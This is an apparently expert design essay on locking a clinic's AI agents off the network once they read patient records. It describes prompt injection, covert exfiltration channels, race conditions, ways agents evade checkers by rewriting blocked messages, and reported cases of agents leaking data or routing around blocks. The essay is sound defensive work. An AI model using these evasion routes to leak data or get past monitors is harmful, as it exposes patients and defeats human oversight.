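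The gate also has to lock before any query to the patient database runs, whatever the query would return. If it locked only when a search found a record, an agent could search for a patient's name together with a disease, get no result and keep its network access. The empty result would reveal that the patient's file doesn't list the disease, and the agent could tell an outsider. Totals can also reveal personal data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes two permitted queries whose answers differ by one taxpayer's exact figure. A gate that looked for personal data in each answer would probably find none and stay unlocked.

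### Closing every route before the record arrives

If the gate returned the record first and closed the network a tenth of a second later, an agent that can run code could leak data in the gap. A language model usually takes longer than that to write its next request, but the agent could have started a script earlier that waits for a new file and sends it immediately. At 100 requests a second, the script could make ten requests in that time. If each request went to one of 1,000 web pages, the ten could carry about 100 bits (10 × log₂ 1,000), enough for three nine-digit numbers.

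Agents that work in parallel create a similar gap. The web agent may still be browsing when the records agent opens the file. If the record reaches the coordinator before the lock reaches the web agent, the coordinator can send the web agent a new instruction that includes a diagnosis.

Requests waiting in a queue are harder to handle because they can change after the gate approves them. If an agent adds the patient's details to a file after the gate approves the upload but before it starts, the system sends a version the gate did not approve. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first dedicated study of such flaws in agents built on language models. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other paper on the subject. That paper showed that web pages can change between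 a browser agent's plan and its action, and that this flaw was common among the ten open-source agents it examined.

The problem also occurs in released software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) analyses 17 security advisories about products that went beyond what someone had approved. In five, the approval remained in effect after a change to something it depended on, such as a script, a setting or a policy. In one of the paper's own tests, a model's permission was withdrawn, but the model never checked whether it was still valid. A lock that relies on agents to check their own status could fail in the same way.

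The gate should therefore check for a lock when the model asks to make a call and again just before the call goes out. The system described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) does this, rechecking the agent's authority, the recipient and the sources of the data before sending each call. In Zhang's 33 test tasks, it allowed no unauthorised effects and wrongly refused nothing, though so few tasks are weak evidence of how well it would stop determined attackers.

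Connections that are already open need attention too. A firewall that refuses only new connections leaves an existing one usable, and a web page left open in a browser can run its own code and contact its site. The clinic's gate could lock in this order:

1. The records agent asks for a record, and the gate holds the request.
2. The gate makes every route out refuse new requests.
3. It cancels queued requests, stops scripts that have network access, and closes open connections and browser pages.
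4. Each route confirms that it has closed.
5. The gate sends the query to the database and returns the result.

If any route fails to confirm, the gate refuses the read. This may annoy staff, but they can try again, and nobody can recall a patient's record once it reaches an outside server. A reply to an earlier request may still arrive after step 3. The gate can accept it but must not follow a redirect in it, because that would be a new request.

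### A mark that never falls

After the record has entered an agent's context, reading something harmless does not remove it. The system therefore keeps a high-water mark, which is the highest sensitivity of any data read so far. If *s*ₜ is the sensitivity of the data read at step *t*, the mark is

*h*ₜ = max(*h*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ).

*AI permissions that only shrink*, from agent-iam-ratchet, describes an open-source library that ties an agent's permissions to the highest sensitivity of any data it has read. For example, if a public page has sensitivity 0 and a patient's record has 3, an agent that reads the page starts with a mark of 0. Reading the record raises the mark to 3, and it stays at 3 when the agent reads the page again. Each rise can remove permissions, and nothing restores them.

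The mark has to be stored where the agent can't change or lose it, so a rule in the prompt is not enough. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes long sessions in which accumulated results push the rules out of the model's context, until the agent hands over tax records it had refused to disclose at the start.

Restoring a saved copy of an agent's state can also undo a lock. If an operator restores a copy from before step 2, the restored mark is low, but the shared files and other agents may still contain the record. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, avoids a similar problem by storing the counters that track withdrawn data outside the saved copies, so restoring a copy can't reset them to earlier values. When Zhang's system creates a new agent from a saved copy, it discards the old agent's pending actions and does not restore permissions that someone has since revoked.

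When labels list the permitted readers, the mark lists only those allowed to read everything the agent has read, so it can get shorter but never longer. An agent that has read the records of two patients being referred to different hospitals can email neither hospital, because only the clinic's staff may read both records. The clinic should therefore handle each patient in a separate session, which also reduces the risk of one patient's details ending up in the other's referral.

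### Which agents to lock

The lock has to cover every agent that the data can reach. A designer can find these agents by drawing an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass data to the second, through messages, files, memory or a shared tool, and then following the arrows from the agent that reads the record. In the clinic, the arrows lead to all four agents. Locking only the records agent there would achieve nothing, because it has no network tools.

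If every exchange between agents passes through a gate, the lock can spread more slowly. The gate keeps a separate high-water mark for each agent. It treats a message from an agent with a higher mark as a read, and locks the recipient before delivering the message. The web agent could then finish a search it began before step 2. It could not start another, because its next instruction would come from the coordinator, which has already received the record.

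Gregory and colleagues used much the same rule in their simulation. They found that the extra spread caused by passing data through intermediaries grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 tool calls. The slower lock will therefore probably save less work on long tasks.

When a receptionist opens a record, the clinic needs to lock network tools in other people's sessions only if those sessions share memory, files or a tool that keeps data between calls with the receptionist's session. Locking every session regardless would cut off a colleague who was checking train times. Keeping each session's storage separate is better than locking the whole system, but if the clinic cannot guarantee that separation, it has to lock every session.

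Agents can also create new agents during a task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models new agents that receive all, a selected part or none of their parent's memory. The paper demonstrates failures in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and reproduces them with models from five other suppliers. Some new agents inherited too much memory or had unrestricted access to tools, and others kept working from information that had changed since they were created.

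In their model, a new agent's role determines its tools. If the clinic followed that rule and new agents didn't inherit their parent's lock, a locked coordinator could create a "web researcher" and regain network access through it. A new agent should therefore start with at least its parent's mark and with no network tool that its parent's lock forbids. This applies even if the new agent inherits no memory, because the parent writes its instructions and can include the patient's details in them. If the parent reads a record after creating other agents, the lock must also apply to those agents.

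Written notes can outlast the agents that write and read them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, the first agent recorded its decisions in a journal. After the first agent acted unsafely, a second agent received an ordinary question and repeated the dangerous action in 42 of 62 runs, although it had never retrieved the withdrawn policy. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 runs. A journal that contains personal data needs the same mark as the agent that wrote it.

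Existing software is weak at withdrawing permission from agents that are already running. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 addressed authority and that almost none offered a way to revoke it dynamically. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves delegation between agents, including revocation at any point in the chain. The clinic should therefore block requests at its own gate rather than wait for each outside service to cancel an agent's credentials.

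### Which tools to remove

A lock designed for dangers other than data exfiltration may disable the wrong tools first. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a lock that responds to detected attacks by disabling destructive tools at its first level and network tools at its second. That order makes sense if the main worry is sabotage. To protect personal data, a lock should disable network tools first, because deleting a file does not disclose it to anyone.

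agent-iam-ratchet removes permission to delete data and run programs once an agent has read confidential data, and permission to write once it has read restricted data. Its web page illustrates the danger with an agent that reads salaries from a staff database and posts them to Slack. But it classes that database as confidential, which leaves the agent free to write. The demonstration blocks the Slack post only because the agent has also read medical records, which are restricted. An agent that had read only the salaries could still post them.

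Even at the highest level, the agent can read. If the developer has classed web fetching as reading, the lock would stop the agent from posting messages but not from fetching web pages, the route that ShadowLeak used.

A safer rule is to classify each tool by whether using it sends anything out. Zhang's system requires each operation to be labeled as bringing information in, sending it out, both or neither. Fetching a page would count as both. Bernstein also classifies web searches, page fetches and even reading GitHub issues as external communication.

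After the clinic's lock, the agents could still open records, edit local files and message one another. They would lose:

- email and posts to outside services;
- web searches, page fetches and DNS lookups;
- tools that run on other organisations' servers;
- network access for any code they run;
- changes to tickets, folders or pages that outsiders can read;
- links and outside images in reports to staff.

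Exempting every service on an allowlist would weaken the lock. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tested a monitor called MCPGuard in seven configurations. Four stopped all direct transfers to the attacker's server, but two other attacks disclosed data to a text-recognition service in every trial under all seven configurations. There were only three trials of each, but the failure is easy to explain because the service was on the allowlist.

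### Locks triggered by untrusted content

Some locks respond to what might influence the agent and ignore what it might disclose. The developer chrismdp, in *Lockbox*, describes an add-on for Claude Code that sorts tools and commands into four categories:

| Category | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Reading or editing a local file | Always allowed |
| Unsafe | Fetching a web page | Always allowed, but locks the session |
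| Acting | Sending an email or publishing code | Blocked once the session is locked |
| Both unsafe and acting | Downloading data and passing it to an outside service | Blocked after the first use |

Code in Claude Code's surrounding program checks each call before it runs. A locked session blocks any command that Lockbox does not recognise, but local work continues. To take an outside action, the user has a fresh agent carry out a written plan.

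Lockbox could prevent many injected commands, but it would be a poor way to protect the clinic's patients. Fetching the hospital's page in step 1 would lock the session, but opening a patient's file would not. The lock would block the referral email in step 4 but still allow the web request in step 3, which a hijacked agent could use to send out the whole record. Lockbox's documentation describes unrestricted page fetching as safe once the tool is installed, because outside actions are blocked, but a page request can itself carry data out. The documentation also lists curl, a command that requests web addresses, in two categories, one of which a locked session would block.

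A third design locks network tools only once the agents have both personal data and untrusted content, whichever came first. This resembles the reasoning behind the Rule of Two.

| Trigger | When it locks the referral | Leaks it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Before step 2 returns the record | Details the agents had before the read |
| Untrusted content, as in Lockbox | At step 1 | Page requests, and any leak from a session that has read nothing from outside |
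| Both | Before step 2 returns the record, because the web page is already in the system | Mistakes, dishonest users and backdoored models in a session with no outside content |

Locking network tools only when a session contains both personal data and untrusted content lets agents do more work. If a clinic looked up opening hours in a separate session, its agents could read a patient's record and email a referral without triggering the lock. But the agents that posted ChatGPT users' images online did so with no known attacker, and a lock that required untrusted content might not have stopped them. Medical records need a lock that personal data alone can trigger. The looser rule might be enough for a list of newsletter subscribers, where a leak would do less harm.

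### The case against locks

The main objection to locks is that they prevent useful work. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, adding policy checks to the basic agent that FIDES used for comparison halved the share of tasks it completed. Those checks mostly concerned untrusted content, but a lock on personal data would also block tasks like the referral. Broad restrictions also block harmless calls. When *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* applied a worst-case label to everything one remote tool returned, the agent completed none of three public posts. With separate labels for each call, it completed two.

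In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. The unprotected agent in these tests can take any action without asking, whereas many real products require a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. The same agent with label checks had to ask only when a call broke the policy, and it completed 35.5%. Their argument is fair for organisations that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, but not for those willing to let agents work unsupervised.

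Another objection is that people will turn the lock off. Bernstein lets operators change its check to a warning or disable it, and recommends the warning for unfamiliar tools at first. The warning helps developers find out which tools conflict, but it leaves data unprotected until someone remembers to change the setting back. In the clinic, only an administrator should be able to turn off the lock, and never during a session that has opened a patient's file.

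Staff can also move their work to other tools. If the drug check fails, a receptionist might paste the patient's medication list into a public chatbot on a phone. The clinic would have no record of the leak, and its log would show that the lock worked. Neither Lockbox's nor Bernstein's documentation reports how often users do this, but the risk is greatest for tasks that staff have to finish anyway.

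Agents can behave in much the same way, as OpenAI's workbook case showed. Whoever locks the network tools should therefore leave internal messages and file sharing working, and tell the agents which approved route to use for the task.

### What reordering recovers

Agents can do some of the work that a lock would prevent before the lock takes effect. Before opening the record, the clinic's agents could collect the hospital's opening hours, a map, the referral desk's address and the hospital's referral form. None of these requests depends on what is in the patient's file. The only drawback is that the agents will sometimes fetch pages they don't need.

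An agent can plan this better if it knows the rules. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which adds planning to FIDES. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent can check the current label of its context. Before the agent reveals a hidden value that would restrict its later actions, it has to explain why it needs the value and list the calls it plans to make next.

With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it reduced total approvals on completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, but overall completion also fell, from 75.7% to 73.2%. These tests hid untrusted data rather than confidential data, so they show that agents can plan around a restriction but do not measure how much work agents would lose under a lock on personal data.

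Poor planning can also trigger restrictions unnecessarily. Costa and colleagues describe a Slack task in which the agent listed all the channels although the user had already named the one it needed. The list contained untrusted text, which lowered the trust level of the agent's context. Similarly, an agent that opened a patient's file only to confirm a name would lose its network access.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data is. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks depend on the data, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Moving requests before the read would recover fewer tasks than these figures suggest, because a task can use the same sequence of calls for every patient and still need to include each patient's data in them. A request can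 move before the read only if neither the decision to send it nor its contents depend on the record.

Step 3 fails this test because the agents have to read the record to find out which drug to look up, and once they have read it, the lock blocks the query.

The clinic could instead download the interactions for all 2,000 drugs before opening the file, and look up the patient's drug locally. The requests would then be the same for every patient who needed that procedure. To hide the procedure as well, the clinic would have to download the interactions for all 500 procedures, which makes a million combinations. This is practical if the supplier offers the whole database as a single download, but probably not if it answers one query at a time.

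Reordering can't help with step 4 either, because the mail agent can't send the patient's details before someone has read them. For the referral to go through, the clinic has to exempt that one email from the lock.

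## When labelled data may be sent and the network reopened

The clinic can let the referral email through without reopening the network. This is a release, which allows labelled data, or something derived from it, to go to a named recipient while the other network tools stay locked. Security researchers call this declassification. Reopening the network is riskier because it gives the agents their network tools back, and they can then choose what to send and to whom.

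The clinic needs a release for the email in step 4, and perhaps another for the drug query in step 3. It could apply a fixed rule, have a checker judge each message, ask a person for approval, or remove the patient's identity from the message. It could also pass the outside work to a fresh agent that receives only a reviewed plan.

### A fixed rule on recipient and fields

SafeFlow, by Dai and colleagues, holds back irreversible actions until the end of a task. It releases an action only if the action is necessary for the task, its target is authorised for that task, and it matches none of the forbidden patterns. A language model can point to evidence for these conditions, but its explanation alone cannot remove a label or authorise sending. An action with no recorded authorisation stays on hold even if it is harmless.

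An attacker can plant a sentence falsely saying that the patient has consented. When Dai and colleagues planted false authorisations in text that SafeFlow's own model read, the attack success rate rose only from 12.7% to 15.4%. The increase was probably small because the model could not approve anything. It could still overlook a sensitive source, and the share of risky actions that kept their original label fell from 98.3% to 93.8%.

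Whether an action is "necessary for the task" is hard to express in code, but the clinic can have a clinician decide it by signing a referral form. The gate would then handle step 4 as follows:

1. It reads the patient's number and the hospital's name from the signed form.
2. It looks up the hospital's address in a directory that only administrators can change, and ignores any address from a web page or an agent.
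3. It copies a fixed list of fields from that patient's record: name, date of birth, contact details, current drugs, allergies, and the diagnoses that the clinician ticked on the form.
4. It sends one plain-text email and refuses to send another for the same form.

The mail agent only submits a request for the gate to send the referral. An instruction planted in the hospital's web page cannot change the address or add another patient's details, because the agent supplies neither the address nor the patient details. If the clinic lets a model write a covering letter, the letter could contain anything in that model's context, so a clinician would have to read the letter before the gate sends it, or write it instead of the model.

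The hospital still receives every field on the list, including any it doesn't need. The clinic's mail provider learns when the clinic refers someone to that hospital, and can read the email unless the clinic encrypts it. If the agent decides when to send, the delay could also leak a few bits of information, but only to the hospital and the mail provider.

### A checker that judges each message

A fixed rule works only for messages someone has anticipated. Suppose a patient's sister asks how she can help after the operation. The clinic might want an agent to reply with general advice and no medical details, but a list of fields cannot describe such a reply.

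FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, divides recipients into three groups:

- **Trusted:** the person the records describe, and anyone that person has approved. Messages to them go through.
- **Untrusted:** accounts on a blocklist, such as known phishing accounts. The gate refuses every message to them.
- **Unknown:** everyone else. If the agent may have used records that the recipient is not allowed to see, the gate sends the message to the checker.

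The checker outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED. It receives those records but not the conversation, so it does not directly receive an outsider's justification for the disclosure.

The paper tests this against outsiders who disguise what they want instead of planting instructions. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from an agent that holds it. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times. The comparison is a system prompt that tells the agent to verify who is asking and get the patient's consent.

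| What the outsider asks the agent to do | Leaked with the consent prompt | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the wrong entries from a list that mixes true and invented facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Write details on a shared page, then reply by email with only "completed" | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The consent prompt failed because the agent often did not identify these tasks as requests for information, and so never started the consent procedure. FlowSeal's gate runs on every outgoing call, however the agent classifies the task.

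This result depends on the checker. On the shared-page attack, leaks rose to 24.9% when the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that allowed all messages to unknown recipients. A rule that blocked all such messages kept leaks at 1.3%, but the agents completed none of the harmless tasks, whereas they completed 72.4% with the checker.

FlowSeal was much worse at sending data it should have sent. In another test, the requests for sensitive records were legitimate and the data's owner was told to consent. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. The paper attributes this to the agents' reluctance to ask for consent. Reluctance can only be part of the reason, because the agents asked 0.71 times per run on average, yet only about a third of runs ended in a disclosure. A clinic that relied on FlowSeal would probably fail to send many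 of its referrals, so the fixed rule is better for step 4.

Approvals also need to be narrower than those in FlowSeal's pseudocode. According to the paper, the owner's consent covers particular records, but the pseudocode lets any message to a trusted recipient through without first checking which records the message draws on. If the clinic copied the pseudocode as written, one approved referral would allow its agents to send that hospital any patient's record.

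The paper proves that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof also assumes that the clinic has registered every sensitive record, and one health detail leaked in the tests because nobody had registered it. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, especially when a sensitive fact is part of a longer sentence. A small trial of FlowSeal with real Gmail and Notion accounts recorded no leaks, but it counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased ones.

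An agent can also rewrite a message that FlowSeal blocks and submit it again. In one published example, the agent asked the checker about a vague rewrite in advance and the checker approved it, but the gate's own check then blocked it. If a checker had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each attempt, an agent with ten attempts would have an 18% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The clinic should therefore end the task after two or three refusals.

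The paper also does not test attacks on the checker. The checker reads the outgoing message, so an attacker who can influence what the agent writes could insert an instruction to answer SAFE. The paper excludes prompt injection from its scope, partly because recent models resist it better. A checker that can release medical records needs to be tested against this attack before anyone relies on it.

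### Asking a person to approve

A person can make decisions that no rule covers, but only if the system does not ask too often. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, describe a way to ask less:

1. Before the agent's next step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the step depends on. The screener is either a language model or a small trained classifier.
2. Ordinary code joins the labels of those parts and hides anything with a more restrictive label from the agent.
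3. The agent chooses a tool call.
4. If the call would break the policy for the joined label, the system asks the user. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

The screener may mistakenly hide something the agent needs or cause a needless question. Such a mistake should not leak the hidden data, because the agent cannot see that data when it writes the call.

Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flight bookings and shopping. With a language model as the screener, the agent completed 83% of them if the user allowed every call the system asked about, and 40% if the user refused them all. The system asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks. When it asked about every call instead, the agent also completed 83%, but the system asked unnecessarily in 11 tasks.

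The system can also show the user which kinds of data a call would disclose, such as a credit card number or a home address. Even the better of the two screeners identified the exact set of categories for only 70% of calls, so users would often decide based on a wrong description. The benchmark is small, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

The protection this gives depends on how well people judge the remaining requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers in the company's experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

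An automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Clinicians may take more care with a patient's record than testers with a stranger's code, but their attention will probably also fade over a long session.

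People may overestimate how carefully they review permission requests. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read these requests carefully. The prompts are often unhelpful too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

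Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that letting users set rules in advance worked less well than having them approve each action. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as sending information or reading private data.

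The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later, and they then approved too many actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Members saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but having fewer prompts did not make them more careful with the ones they saw.

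From Yan's figures, people who had to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than the 13.6% overall in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's shorter session and plainer prompts may have helped, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

For the clinic, this suggests one approval for each referral and none for routine steps. The approval prompt should name the patient, the recipient and the fields, and ordinary code should take these from the message itself, because a hijacked agent could describe the message falsely. The approval should apply only to that exact message. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved. If an agent changed the recipient or added an attachment after the clinician approved the email, the custodian would refuse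 to send it.

Human approval should be an extra check on top of the fixed rule and should never override it. A tired receptionist who clicks "yes" without checking could then send an unnecessary referral to the right hospital, but the rule would still stop a patient's record from going to a stranger.

### Redaction, tokens and the drug query

Redaction removes the parts of a message that the recipient does not need. Tokenisation replaces them with stand-ins, such as a random code in place of the patient's name, and the clinic keeps the table that links each code to a person. The recipient can then return a result for the code, and the gate can match that result to the patient.

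If the clinic calculates a code directly from a patient's nine-digit identity number, someone who knows the method can recover the number by trying all billion possibilities. At a million a second, this would take them less than 17 minutes. Random codes avoid this, but if a patient keeps the same code, the recipient can link all the messages about that patient. The clinic should use a new random code for each request unless the recipient needs to link requests about the same patient.

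The drug query in step 3 does not need a name or a code, because the reply can go straight back to the session that sent it. But the rest of the query may still identify the patient. Suppose the patient takes eight drugs and the clinic sends them all in one query. Eight drugs chosen from 2,000 make about 6 × 10²¹ possible lists. Doctors prescribe some drugs together far more often than others, but a list that long may still belong to only one person in the area.

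Dai and colleagues added labels for this problem to a larger version of SafeFlow's policy. One marks data that could link an anonymous record to a person, and another marks details that are harmless separately but risky in combination. The policy blocks data with either label from being sent unless there is explicit evidence that it can be released. The labels still depend on a model or a person noticing the risk.

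The clinic has three ways to check the drugs:

| Method | What outsiders still learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Look them up in a database on the clinic's own machines | That the clinic uses the database, and when it downloads updates | Someone has to keep it current |
| Send one drug and the procedure in each query | That someone at the clinic probably takes the drug and is due for the procedure, and roughly when | The service may link queries that arrive close together |
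| Send all the drugs in one query | A full medication list, which may identify the patient | The most revealing of the three |

The local database is best if the clinic can get one, provided it downloads updates on a fixed schedule and not whenever a patient's case calls for an update. An out-of-date copy could be missing a dangerous interaction, so the gate should block any copy older than a set age.

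If the clinic has to query an outside service, the code that fills in the query should also decide which drugs to check and in what order. If a hijacked agent could choose any subset of the eight drugs, the choice would carry up to 8 bits, and the order could carry up to 15 more (log₂ 8! ≈ 15.3). Checking every drug once, in alphabetical order and at fixed intervals, removes both choices.

### A fresh agent with a reviewed plan

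Some tasks need network access after the agents have read a record. For example, staff may want to look up directions to the hospital and print them for the patient. The locked agent can write a plan, a person can review it, and a new agent with an empty context and network access can carry it out. Lockbox, the add-on that locks Claude Code after it reads web content, uses this method.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, which is some evidence that people review plans more carefully than single actions. But users may often reject a plan because it would produce poor work, so the figure does not show that they would notice a leak.

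The plan is also a message from an agent that has read the patient's record, so it carries the record's label. A search for "hospitals with wheelchair access and a dialysis unit" would reveal a lot about the patient. The plan may also contain a planted instruction if the locked agent read a malicious page earlier. A reviewer could miss a revealing detail or a planted instruction in several paragraphs of text. A safer plan is a form on which the agent picks from a few fixed tasks, such as "get directions to the hospital", while code fills in the hospital's name from the signed referral. If there are eight such tasks, the agent's choice reveals at most 3 bits.

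### What has to be gone before the network reopens

Clearing the conversation removes the record from one agent's context, but copies may remain elsewhere. As with a lock applied before the read, the new session's requests can reveal no more about the record than what carries over into that session. If only a status of "sent", "failed" or "needs attention" carries over, the requests can reveal at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, about the record. If a summary of the record remains in a shared folder, they can reveal as much as the summary contains.

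The sent folder holds a copy of the data that is easy to overlook. Zhong and colleagues warn about a system where one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages labelled as public. An agent could read its own email back and get the private data without its private label. After step 4, the clinic's referral would be in the sent folder, where a new session that could search the mailbox would find it.

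A planted instruction can also take effect after the network is reopened. Suppose the hospital's web page contains an instruction for the web agent to save a note saying that patient files should go to an outside address as soon as email works. The lock would stop the agents from sending the files during the referral. But if the note and a copy of the record were both still stored the next morning, a new agent could read them and send the data. Deleting only the record would protect this patient, but an agent that later read the note and opened another patient's file could send that file.

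Work in progress can also outlast the session. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent may continue after its parent changes the plan, and that a stored result may remain after someone loses the right to see the source. A queued message may become invalid because a contact has changed or someone has withdrawn an approval. If a mail server never confirms delivery, a retry could send the same email twice.

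Before it restores any network tools, the clinic's gate should therefore:

1. stop every agent and script that the record could have reached, including agents created during the task;
2. cancel queued messages and any approvals that nobody has used;
3. delete the session's contexts, temporary files and tool caches;
4. move anything the clinic must keep, such as the sent referral, to storage that the new session cannot read without triggering the lock again;
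5. discard memory and notes that the agents wrote after reading outside content, or keep them out of the new session;
6. start new agents from a clean copy that the old ones could not change.

The order of these steps matters because an agent that is still running could write a new copy after the gate has deleted the old ones. If the gate cannot confirm any of these steps, the network should stay closed. Agents should have no say in the decision, because a hijacked agent would report that everything was clean.

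This is much easier if the clinic gives each referral its own temporary machine and storage. The gate can then delete the whole machine after step 5 instead of searching for copies. Staff who need the web during the referral can use a separate online session that shares nothing with that machine, but the clinic has to treat whatever they type there as a possible disclosure.
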